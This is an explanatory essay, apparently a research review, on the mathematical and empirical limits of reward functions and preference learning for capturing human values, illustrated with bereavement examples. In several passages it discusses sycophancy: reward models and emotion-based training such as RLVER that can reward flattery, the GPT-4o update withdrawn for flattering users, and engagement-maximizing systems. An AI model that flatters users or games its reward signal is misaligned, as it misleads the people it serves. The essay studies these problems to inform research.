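A chatbot using shard theory would notice that different influences shape the woman's decisions when she reads the letters at night and when she is at the office in the morning. That could help it predict when she will want to talk, but the theory gives it no reason to favor her desire to read the letters over her desire to sleep.

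Nobody appears to have tested any of these recommendations on bereaved people. Researchers have tested some of the psychology behind them, including the separation of wanting from liking and the effect of past rewards on attention. But it is still a hypothesis that the brain stores its forecasts of reward in feelings about concepts, as is the claim that most human values are shards. The proposal for three reward functions included a plan for small questionnaires but no results. Some researchers have trained AI systems on emotion scores, but Sotala's value learner would also need information on what each emotion was about. The painkiller suggests an experiment that doesn't require an AI, which is to ask bereaved people whether they would take a harmless pill that ended their grief, and whether they would still take it if it worked by making them care less about the person who died.

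## Mathematical limits on what reward can express and choices can reveal

Even if psychologists agreed on a theory of what people care about, and the bereaved woman's attachment to her sister was a fact about her on that theory, a developer would still have to write a reward function that expresses the attachment. The developer would also have to learn, usually from the woman's behaviour, that this function describes her better than another does. Computer scientists have proved limits on both tasks, and the two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. More data won't help if no suitable function exists, and even when one does, the data may fit many wrong functions equally well.

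### A ring and its replica

A widow wears the ring her husband gave her at their wedding. A jeweller makes a copy that matches it down to the last scratch. If a burglar took the original and left the copy, she would grieve when she found out.

Suppose a reward function scores a wedding ring and an exact copy using only their present features, such as metal, weight, engraving and scratches. These features are identical, so both rings get the same score. Better training can't change this, because a function has only one output for each input. If the input also includes where each ring has been since the wedding, the function can give the original a 10 and the copy a 1.

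The widow can't tell the rings apart by looking. If nobody discovers the swap, she will never feel her loss, just as the mother in the experience machine never feels the loss of her son. A system that used the widow's feelings as its reward would lose no reward by letting the burglar swap the rings.

### What a reward without memory leaves out

Most reward functions in reinforcement learning are Markov, which means that they depend only on the present state or on the latest step from one state to the next. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows what she wants and writes a reward function for a learner to maximize. She might have in mind a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. The paper proves that each of these three kinds of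 task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

Their smallest examples have two states and two actions. In one of them, Bob must take each action in exactly one state. For example, suppose an AI system plans Christmas for a family with two grown-up sisters, Anna and Beth. The state is whether the year is odd or even, and the action is choosing whose house to use. The family would be happy with either way of alternating, but if one sister hosted every year, the other would be hurt.

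Let a1 and a2 be the rewards for Anna's house in odd and even years, and b1 and b2 the rewards for Beth's. If both ways of alternating are to be best, their two-year totals must equal some maximum M:

a1 + b2 = M and b1 + a2 = M.

Using the same house every year must score less:

a1 + a2 < M and b1 + b2 < M.

Adding the first pair gives a1 + a2 + b1 + b2 = 2M. Adding the second pair makes the same sum less than 2M, which is a contradiction. So any reward that makes both ways of alternating optimal also makes it optimal to go to Anna's every year.

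*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. A Markov reward, which doesn't depend on history, determines a set of best actions for each state, and every policy that picks from those sets is optimal. The reward therefore can't require actions in one state to match, or differ from, actions in another. Some kinds of loyalty depend on such a match. A man may not mind which of two football clubs he supports as long as he never changes sides, but a Markov reward that makes either club acceptable each Saturday also makes it acceptable to switch every week.

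In another example by Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Similarly, a wife may care whether her husband would stay with her if she became seriously ill, even if she never does. If she stays healthy, a reward that adds up what happens can't distinguish a husband who would stay from one who wouldn't. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find such examples unsatisfying because the goal depends on outcomes that can't occur. This objection seems fair if the aim is to get a robot across a room, but people often care about what someone would have done.

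It is hard to say how many human concerns are like this. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible tasks under nearly all the conditions they tried. The proportion of inexpressible tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random tasks may not resemble the things people care about. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none, but it requires a full description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour. Such a description could be written for the Christmas problem, but it would be very hard to write one for a marriage.

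### Adding memory

The designer can solve this problem by putting more information into the state. If the state includes who hosted last year, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the house changes.

Bowling and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original result, work out how far this reply goes. They start from preferences over whole histories and over gambles between histories. If the preferences satisfy four conditions from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, there is a function u that gives each history a number. The reward for an event is then the difference the event makes:

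reward = u(history with the event) − u(history without it).

If the widow's history is worth 100 before the burglary and 91 after, the burglary has a reward of −9, even though the ring in her house looks the same.

This reward may require remembering everything that has happened. If each day can go in ten ways, thirty days have 10^30 possible histories. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as a reason to doubt that systems could learn such rewards in general. A developer can shrink the problem by storing only what matters, such as whether the ring is the original, but she has to know in advance what matters. The problem is smaller for chatbots in one respect, because a reward model that scores a whole conversation has a record of everything the user typed. It still lacks facts the user never mentioned, such as a marriage.

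For a Markov reward, preferences must also satisfy a fifth condition. When future rewards count as much as present ones, the condition is roughly that if two futures are equally likely and an event will come before only one of them, it doesn't matter which. Suppose a man's brother is equally likely to die this month or live for years, and the man can apologize in only one case. The condition requires him not to care which, but many people would want the apology to come before the death. The developer can represent this preference by adding to the state whether the brothers have made up, so that dying unreconciled is a different event from dying reconciled.

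Extra memory doesn't help when preferences fail the original four conditions. One of these is completeness, which requires a person to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. The woman who couldn't choose between democracy and material security fails it, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that justice and mercy may be incomparable too. Another condition, continuity, requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose a parent prefers an ordinary day with an extra dollar to an ordinary day, and prefers either to the death of her child. Continuity implies that she would accept some small enough chance of the child's death in exchange for the dollar. Many parents would say that no chance is small enough, but they also drive across town with their child in the car to save a few dollars, so continuity may describe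 their behaviour even if they reject it. Incompleteness is harder to explain away, because people can remain unable to rank two options after thinking about them for years.

Part of the difficulty comes from using a single number for reward. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterize every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The designer could keep a separate score for each of the two sisters and require that neither score stay at zero. This fits the view that people value things in different ways, though someone still has to decide what the system should do when it can't satisfy every requirement.

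### Why a man visits a grave

Suppose a suitable reward function does exist, and an AI system has to infer it by watching what people do. A man visits his wife's grave every Sunday. He may go because he loves her, because he feels guilty about how he treated her, or because he has gone every Sunday for twenty years and no longer thinks about it. If his car broke down, the system could offer him a lift if he goes out of love. If he goes out of guilt, it might do more good by helping him talk to someone, and if he goes out of habit, he might be just as happy at home.

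Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes:

p(R) = behaviour.

The observer knows the man's behaviour and wants to infer R, the man's reward function. This is like trying to work out the first of two numbers knowing only that they multiply to 12. Any reward function fits the man's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that has him visit the grave on Sundays regardless of what he wants.

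More observation doesn't solve the problem, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation. To interpret even a deliberate test, the observer needs some assumption about how feelings lead to actions. Suppose his daughter tells him that her mother forgave him long ago, and he stops going. This is evidence of guilt only if guilty people stop once they feel forgiven and loving people don't. He may have loved his wife and, after that conversation, couldn't bear to stand there.

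Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the man wants nothing and just acts as he does. In another, he wants to do exactly what he is doing at every moment. In a third, he hates everything he does and always picks the worst option by his own standards. Each program needs a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation would probably be longer, since it would also have to specify how grief affects his judgement and which of his actions were mistakes.

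They also show that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation of behaviour from its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner aims for the lowest reward instead of the highest, predicts the same behaviour and makes the program barely longer. A man who treasures his Sundays at the grave and chooses what he most wants behaves exactly like a man who dreads them and chooses what he least wants.

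Nobody takes the second explanation seriously, and people guess one another's motives every day, often correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about what humans want and how they reason, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation alone. Any system that infers values from behaviour needs such assumptions too. RLHF makes one by using the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats departures from a rater's preferences as random error. If people repeatedly choose flattering answers against their better judgement, a model built on that assumption will treat flattery as something they want.

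Another way to learn what a person wants is to examine their thought process. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner, we would know which goal she had. For a human Alice, though, we would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob, and this again requires interpretation.

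### A mild majority and a grieving minority

Pooling many people's choices creates a further problem, because their judgements can depend on things that aren't in the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these things hidden context. They can include a rater's income, mood or recent bereavement.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to close a dead parent's bank account. Answer A begins by acknowledging the loss, while answer B goes straight to the forms. Of the raters, 60% mildly prefer B, by 1 point on some common scale. The other 40% are grieving themselves and strongly prefer A, by 10 points. Everyone chooses the answer they prefer, so B wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it a lead of about 0.41. But the average advantage of A is

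0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

Now suppose the grieving raters prefer A by only 1.2 points. The average becomes 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12, so B is slightly better, although every rater makes the same choice as before. No method that uses only these choices can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which answer is better on average.

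The example assumes that raters never make mistakes, but mistakes would help show how strong their preferences are. If each rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula, those with a 1-point preference for B would choose it only 73% of the time, while the grieving raters would almost always choose A. B would then win about 44% of the comparisons, so A would come out ahead. This depends on people making more mistakes when they care less, and it doesn't help distinguish between strong preferences, because a preference of 10 points and one of 100 both produce the same choice practically every time.

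With more than two answers, how any two of them rank also depends on the others being compared. The researchers prove that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose a third answer, C, is added, a clumsy condolence. The majority rank the answers B, A, C, and the grieving raters rank them A, C, B. A beats B 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The reward model now ranks A above B, although nobody has changed their mind about either. If the majority realized this, they could return B to first place by pretending to like C better than A.

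Comparisons generally still rank answers correctly when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as a rater's haste might. Grief can distort the ranking because it makes one particular answer matter much more to some people.

Whether the average is the right goal is also debatable. To calculate it, we have to assume that a 10 from one person means ten times as much as a 1 from another. It also favours whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who wants to protect the bereaved would have to explain why their strong feelings should count for more than a zealot's.

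As a partial remedy, the researchers train reward models to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The model attributed more of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on both kinds of data together than when trained on each separately. Penalizing answers with disputed scores also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. One version scored the harmful reply higher on 13% of these prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. For the bank account question, a wide range could show the developer that raters disagree about A, but not that the people who prefer A care more.

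Following the same person's choices over time can reveal more about what they value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform with popular items that everyone likes moderately and niche items that a few people love. If one person in a hundred loves the niche items, these are worth 99 to that person and −1 to everyone else. When such people are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows the niche items, because people click no more on items they love than on items they like. The alternative is to start by offering each person one item of each type and see which they pick. In the paper's calculations for a platform that plans well ahead, this raises users' total benefit by 53% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. It works because people who love the niche items soon reveal this through their choices. A reward model trained on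 anonymous, pooled comparisons has no record of each person's choices.

### Longer use without a happier user

Even a complete record of one person's choices can mislead, because the person may have conflicting preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

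In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two systems share control over whether to continue. Each item appeals to the impulsive system with probability p, and if it does, the user continues. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. While the reflective system is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. It remains interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to the user elsewhere.

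A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective system has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second part, the user has had enough but can't leave until the impulsive system lets go. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

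net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Let v be 3 and W be 1. The following cases, worked out from these formulas, show two ways to double the length of a session:

| Change to the content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| It interests the user for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| It is harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions get longer until p reaches 10/11, where they average 15 items and the net benefit is zero. Beyond that point, the user would be better off never visiting, so they stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only p, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. The platform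 in the model wants to make its users happy, but it mistakes their behaviour for what they want.

The researchers show that maximizing engagement is nearly best for users if none of the content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. But engagement can be a poor guide even when users aren't impulsive, as when a platform serves a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. To learn which of these conditions hold, a platform can survey its users, as the researchers suggest, and outsiders can audit the platform.

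The model counts only the reflective system's benefit, a perspective the researchers say they chose. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It seems right for crisps. But suppose a woman means to spend ten minutes on her dead sister's photographs and is still looking two hours later. The model would attribute most of that time to impulse, while she might say it was the only part of the day that mattered.

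### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that they never get to choose. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls predicting these the value generalization problem. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, since he has never seen how the cousin behaves towards scorpions.

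De Font-Reaulx argues that values bear rational relations to one another, and that a system could use these relations to work out values it has never observed. (He uses "value" loosely and says readers may substitute "desire" or "preference".) On his account, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it zero, and she believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth

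(0.05 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = 15.

If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

A system using standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's getting the vaccine that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This would mistake a means for an end, and the system would have no basis for predicting that she would also avoid a friend with a cough. De Font-Reaulx thinks the usual utility functions contribute to this mistake because they represent how much a person values something but not why.

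This seems to be a good account of scorpions and vaccines, but the ring is harder to explain. The widow's reason for keeping it isn't that it makes anything else more likely. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, its value would have to be mostly worth in itself, which the formula doesn't help us predict. Yet anyone who knew she had loved her husband could predict that she would grieve over losing the ring but not the box it came in. So values seem to have a structure that helps with prediction, but that structure must include more than means and ends. A system would also need to understand that a thing can matter because of who gave it.

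The structure also doesn't remove the need for assumptions about how people reason. If Miriam isn't choosing sensibly given her beliefs, her vaccination isn't evidence that she fears the flu. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when someone values something because of a false belief, such as a smoker who values smoking because they think it is harmless.

### What asking people can settle

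Asking people a different question removes some of these limits. If the raters scored the two answers about the bank account instead of choosing between them, a model fitted to the scores by least squares would learn each answer's average score and rank A higher. This assumes that raters use the scale in the same way. The scale also has a maximum, so a grieving rater who gives A the top score can't show that she would have scored it higher. Platforms can also ask users how long they meant to stay. In the Kleinberg model, someone who wanted five items and looked at ten must have viewed the other five on impulse, which gives a p of 5/6.

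In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) recommend asking people about their preferences over their own preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. A recommender could show a user the preferences it has inferred and let her say whether she agrees. They recognize that a system might then try to change what she wishes she liked.

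Asking people about their feelings doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because answering is also behaviour. If the man at the grave says he goes out of love, his words also fit a planner that makes him say "love" whatever he feels. A developer has to assume something about when people are sincere, for instance that they usually describe their feelings honestly if they have no reason to hide them. That assumption is sensible and would make his answer much better evidence than another year of watching him visit on Sundays, but it may not apply if he goes out of guilt, which people do have reason to hide.

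Asking can't reveal a ranking that doesn't exist, either. If the woman choosing between two countries can't say which is better, more questions may help her decide or may only confirm that she can't. If the form has only two buttons, she will still have to press one, and the reward model will treat her answer like any other preference.

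## Experiments on reward models and on emotion used as reward

The mathematical results show how a reward model could miss what people care about, but not how badly the reward models in use miss it. Researchers can study this directly, because a reward model scores any answer to any question. They can take a question about what matters most and see which answers score highest.

### Scoring every one-word answer

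Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Developers had made each one by taking an ordinary language model, either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and training it further on comparisons between answers. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit in which a language model processes and produces text, often a word or part of one. Llama has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000.

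Two reward models from the same developer gave rather different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". When the researchers searched for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, they found "Jews" among the answers both to the question about the greatest thing ever and to the one about the worst. If the model had only learned to associate Jews with bad things, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in answers that raters rejected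 as offensive, so the model learned to give the words themselves low scores.

These reward model scores measure how acceptable an answer is as well as how good the thing it names is. Noncommittal replies such as "depends" scored well as answers to both what the best thing ever is and what the worst is. Favouring such replies makes sense for a chatbot that has to avoid offending people, but it means we can't read a reward model's scores as a list of what people value.

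The scores also depend on how the question is worded. When the question was about the best thing, most models separated good things more finely than bad things. When it was about the worst thing, this reversed on average, but clearly in only five of the ten models. People show a similar effect. Given a choice between an exciting but expensive holiday and a dull but easy one, they tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. Since raters normally say which answer is better, Christian and colleagues worry that reward models learn too little about the differences between bad answers. Such differences could matter a lot to a grieving user, who might receive a clumsy condolence or a cruel one.

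The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two Wikipedia topics and pick the one they rank higher. The data included about 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 topics. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between a model and the volunteers was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means they agreed on about 64.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with one another on about 77.5% of pairs.

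The volunteers ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Breathing ranked 16th or 17th for the volunteers and about 321st for the models. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first, and another ranked "sports bra" first. The volunteers are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered for themselves, so we can't treat their ranking as the correct one. But words for feelings ranked higher with the models than with the volunteers, which doesn't fit very well with the common complaint that reward models leave out feeling.

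Even so, a high score for "unconditional love" is very different from emotional value. The widow in the copied-ring example cares about one particular ring because a particular man gave it to her. Someone could agree that love is the greatest thing ever without knowing that this ring matters to her, and a reward model could likewise score love highly without representing the ring's importance to her.

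### Values from before the ratings

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even though how often people use a word has little to do with how good an answer it is. The researchers suspected that the scores carry over something from the underlying language model.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Words for "agency" concern individual goals (success, skill, freedom), and words for "communion" concern relationships (love, family, friends). The researchers scored both groups as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For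 the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected.

The difference between the Gemma and Llama models is moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma models included five about communion, such as "love", and none about agency, such as "freedom". In the Llama models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

The same difference appears in the Gemma and Llama language models before any training on preferences. To measure it, the researchers ran the mathematics of RLHF backwards and treated the difference between the two language models as though a reward had produced it:

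implied reward = β × ln(probability in Llama / probability in Gemma) + a constant.

This formula gives too much weight to meaningless tokens. If the probability of such a token is one in a billion for Gemma and one in a million for Llama, the logarithm is about 6.9, although neither model would produce the token in practice. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.0000035 for the meaningless token. If Gemma answered "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the result would be 0.35 × ln 6, or about 0.63.

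By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first among the about 85,500 tokens that the two models share, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Next the researchers trained two reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between them shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking before it had closed. Words like "families" and "marriages" rose in the Llama model and "choice" rose in the Gemma model, so each was moving towards the other. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference. That wasn't enough for models built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which leaned towards communion even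 more than Gemma did. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking gap, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. Murthy and colleagues (2026) also found that differences between base models narrow during training without disappearing.

This is probably because comparisons constrain the reward model's scores only for answers somewhat like the ones raters saw. Few raters have ever had to choose between "love" and "freedom", so training on comparisons leaves the model's scores for those answers mostly unchanged.

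This inheritance isn't entirely bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested supplementing choices with what language models learn from text about how people use value words, and inheritance is one way to do that. But Llama and Gemma inherit different leanings, and a developer who picks one of them for its speed or price also gets its leanings, which no rater chose. A preferentist can fairly blame this on how developers train reward models rather than on preferences, and more data did reduce the inheritance.

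### Predicting votes from values

If people build their preferences out of values, a system that represents those values should predict the preferences better. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Reddit, where users vote comments up or down in thousands of separate communities. The task was to predict which of two comments in a community had more upvotes minus downvotes.

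PrefPalette uses 19 attributes of a comment. Nine concern style and manners, such as humour, politeness, sarcasm and empathy. The other ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and include achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. To train a small model to recognize an attribute, the researchers have a much larger model rewrite comments with more or less of it while keeping the content the same. The small model learns to tell which version has more, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A final model takes the comment and all 19 attributes as input and learns how much weight to give each attribute in each community. During training the researchers gradually hide the attributes, so that the finished model doesn't need them.

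PrefPalette was right on an average of 84.9% of pairs across 45 communities, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained on these votes. A fairer comparison is with a version of PrefPalette that was trained on the votes but lacked the attributes, which was right on 83.7%. Adding only the ten values raised this to 84.4%, and adding only the nine style attributes raised it to 84.5%.

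Information about values improved accuracy, but by less than one percentage point. This result fits two explanations. Values may have little to do with which comments people vote for, or a model trained on enough votes may learn the relevant values itself, so that labelling them adds little. The second explanation would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn values from choices, at least while the situation stays the same. PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% when it was trained on data from 2022 and tested on comments from January 2023.

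The learned weights mostly look sensible. Supportiveness matters most in a community for people raised by narcissistic parents, and length matters most in one where historians answer questions. But the relationships behind these weights can be weak. In the historians' community, the correlation between a comment's length and its votes was only 0.12.

Li and colleagues prefer votes to ratings because paid raters may give respectable answers. In their example, a rater recommends the documentary *Planet Earth* for a relaxing evening when people would rather watch *Love Island*. This may well happen, but it wouldn't make the vote right and the rating wrong. The rater may be reporting what she approves of and the voter what he wants, and a person can sincerely have both attitudes to the same programme. The researchers also acknowledge that votes may show what is popular in one place rather than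 what is desirable.

The best-known study of what raters reward is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had a language model label the answers for features such as truthfulness and friendliness, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. At the time this was mainly a result about datasets, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

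### Rewarding a system for how someone feels

If choices are a poor guide to feelings, a developer could try rewarding a system for feelings directly. In an early attempt, *Visceral Machines* (2019), McDuff and Kapoor recorded people's pulses as they drove in a simulator and trained a network to predict the pulse response from the view of the road. They used the prediction as an extra reward for a simulated car learning to drive. The car learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

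This worked because a driver's fear is nearly always about crashing, which the car should avoid. A pulse doesn't show what caused it, so if the drivers had been listening to a thriller on the radio, the network might have learned partly from their reactions to the story.

Chatbots can get at feelings through words. Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CheerBots*, trained one model to play a person describing a problem and another to respond. The reward was the change in how pleasant the first speaker's emotion was:

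reward = valence after the conversation − valence before it.

On the valence scale used, "afraid" scores −0.12 and "joyful" scores 0.85, so moving someone from fear to joy would give a reward of 0.97.

Human judges found the results more empathetic. They compared the best version that chose its replies from a fixed stock with the same kind of model without the emotion reward, and preferred the first 52.7% of the time and the second 28.3%, calling the rest a tie. But the emotion reward also reduced the model's accuracy at picking a real listener's reply out of 100 candidates, from about 65% to 25%. Although a reply can be good without being the one a particular person gave, the drop suggests that the model had moved some way from how people respond to each other's troubles, towards whatever cheered up the simulated speaker.

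### A simulated user with a hidden intention

The most developed system of this kind comes from a team at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a language model called DeepSeek-V3 play users who needed support, and trained a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, to talk to them. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios about matters such as academic stress and quarrels with other people. A training conversation goes like this:

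1. The simulator receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, and opens with a message.
2. The model in training replies.
3. The simulator reasons about how this person would feel on reading the reply, writes down the person's thoughts and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It writes the person's next message to suit the new mood, and the model replies again.
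5. The conversation ends when the person's emotional goal is met, when the score drops to zero or after ten turns.
6. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

Suppose the simulated user is a man who has quarrelled with his brother. He asks whether he was right, and his hidden intention is to hear that it isn't too late to make up. If his score starts at 40 and ends at 80, the reward is 0.8, even if a frank remark lowers his score to 30 along the way. The reward therefore doesn't penalize a remark that stings, provided he feels better within ten turns.

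The researchers trained some versions to write out their reasoning before each reply. The best of these improved as follows:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average final score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support, conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| General chat, average final score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| General chat, conversations ending below 10 | 58% | 30% |
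| Mathematics problems solved | 77.8% | 76.6% |

In emotional support, this brought a small model level with the tested version of GPT-4o, which scored 79.9. In general chat, the small model remained well behind GPT-4o's 80.9. Its learning carried over only partly to general chat, even though the simulated users there had much the same design.

### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The word "verifiable" comes from training that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

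An emotion score can't be checked against a correct answer. Wang and colleagues call it verifiable because the simulator is consistent and derives the score from written steps of reasoning about the person's character, goals and conversation so far. The written reasoning is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, which gives only a number, because a researcher can read why a score jumped from 40 to 80. But a simulator can be consistently wrong, and someone could follow its reasoning at every step and still doubt that a real person would feel that way.

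The researchers report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationship quality and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. This is some evidence that the scores are valid, and a good reason to use the simulator to compare chatbots that were not trained on it. It gives weaker support for trusting the scores of a chatbot that was trained on it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including replies that the simulator mistakenly scores too high.

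The main tests don't rule this out, because DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. If it overrates a certain kind of warm reply, the model will learn to give that reply and will score well on the test for doing so. In one comparison, the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please, and the same trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. The drop isn't necessarily all due to flattery, since some people are harder to comfort, but it does show that the score depends partly on the simulated user's character.

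Training on the harder users didn't help, either. A model trained on them scored 66.4 with ordinary users and 44.7 with the hard ones, worse on both than the model trained on ordinary users. The researchers think that reserved users gave too little feedback for a weak model to learn from. The people who say least about their feelings may also be the hardest to learn about in other ways.

DeepSeek-V3 sorted the model's replies into types of support. Over training, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The effect of advice supports this view. Though rare, it went from upsetting the simulated users to helping them, which suggests that the model learned when to offer it. People in distress often do want to be heard before anyone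 suggests a plan. But a flatterer would also praise a user's qualities, thoughts and actions, and a simulated user who feels better for it gives the same reward whether or not the praise was deserved.

### Rewarding relative improvement

A person who contacts a hotel's booking service after losing a reservation will be annoyed whatever the chatbot says first. If the reward is how the customer feels, the chatbot gets a low reward for a good reply. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, deal with this by comparing replies with each other. At a given point in the conversation their system produces several replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion, which counts as +1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward, which they call the emotion advantage, is

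(emotion after this reply − average over the replies) / standard deviation over the replies.

Suppose the chatbot writes four replies to the annoyed customer. Three leave him dissatisfied (−1 each) and one brings him to neutral (0). The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The reply that calmed him gets a normalised score of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and the other three get about −0.6 each. The chatbot receives a strong signal in favour of the best reply, although none of the replies made him happy. If all four replies leave him equally dissatisfied, the system discards them because there is nothing to learn from them.

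With an absolute score, a system that can choose or steer its users could score highly by attracting cheerful ones. The emotion advantage also removes this incentive, because it always compares replies to the same person at the same moment. However, it loses information about how strong the emotion is, so a mildly pleased customer and an overjoyed one both count as +1.

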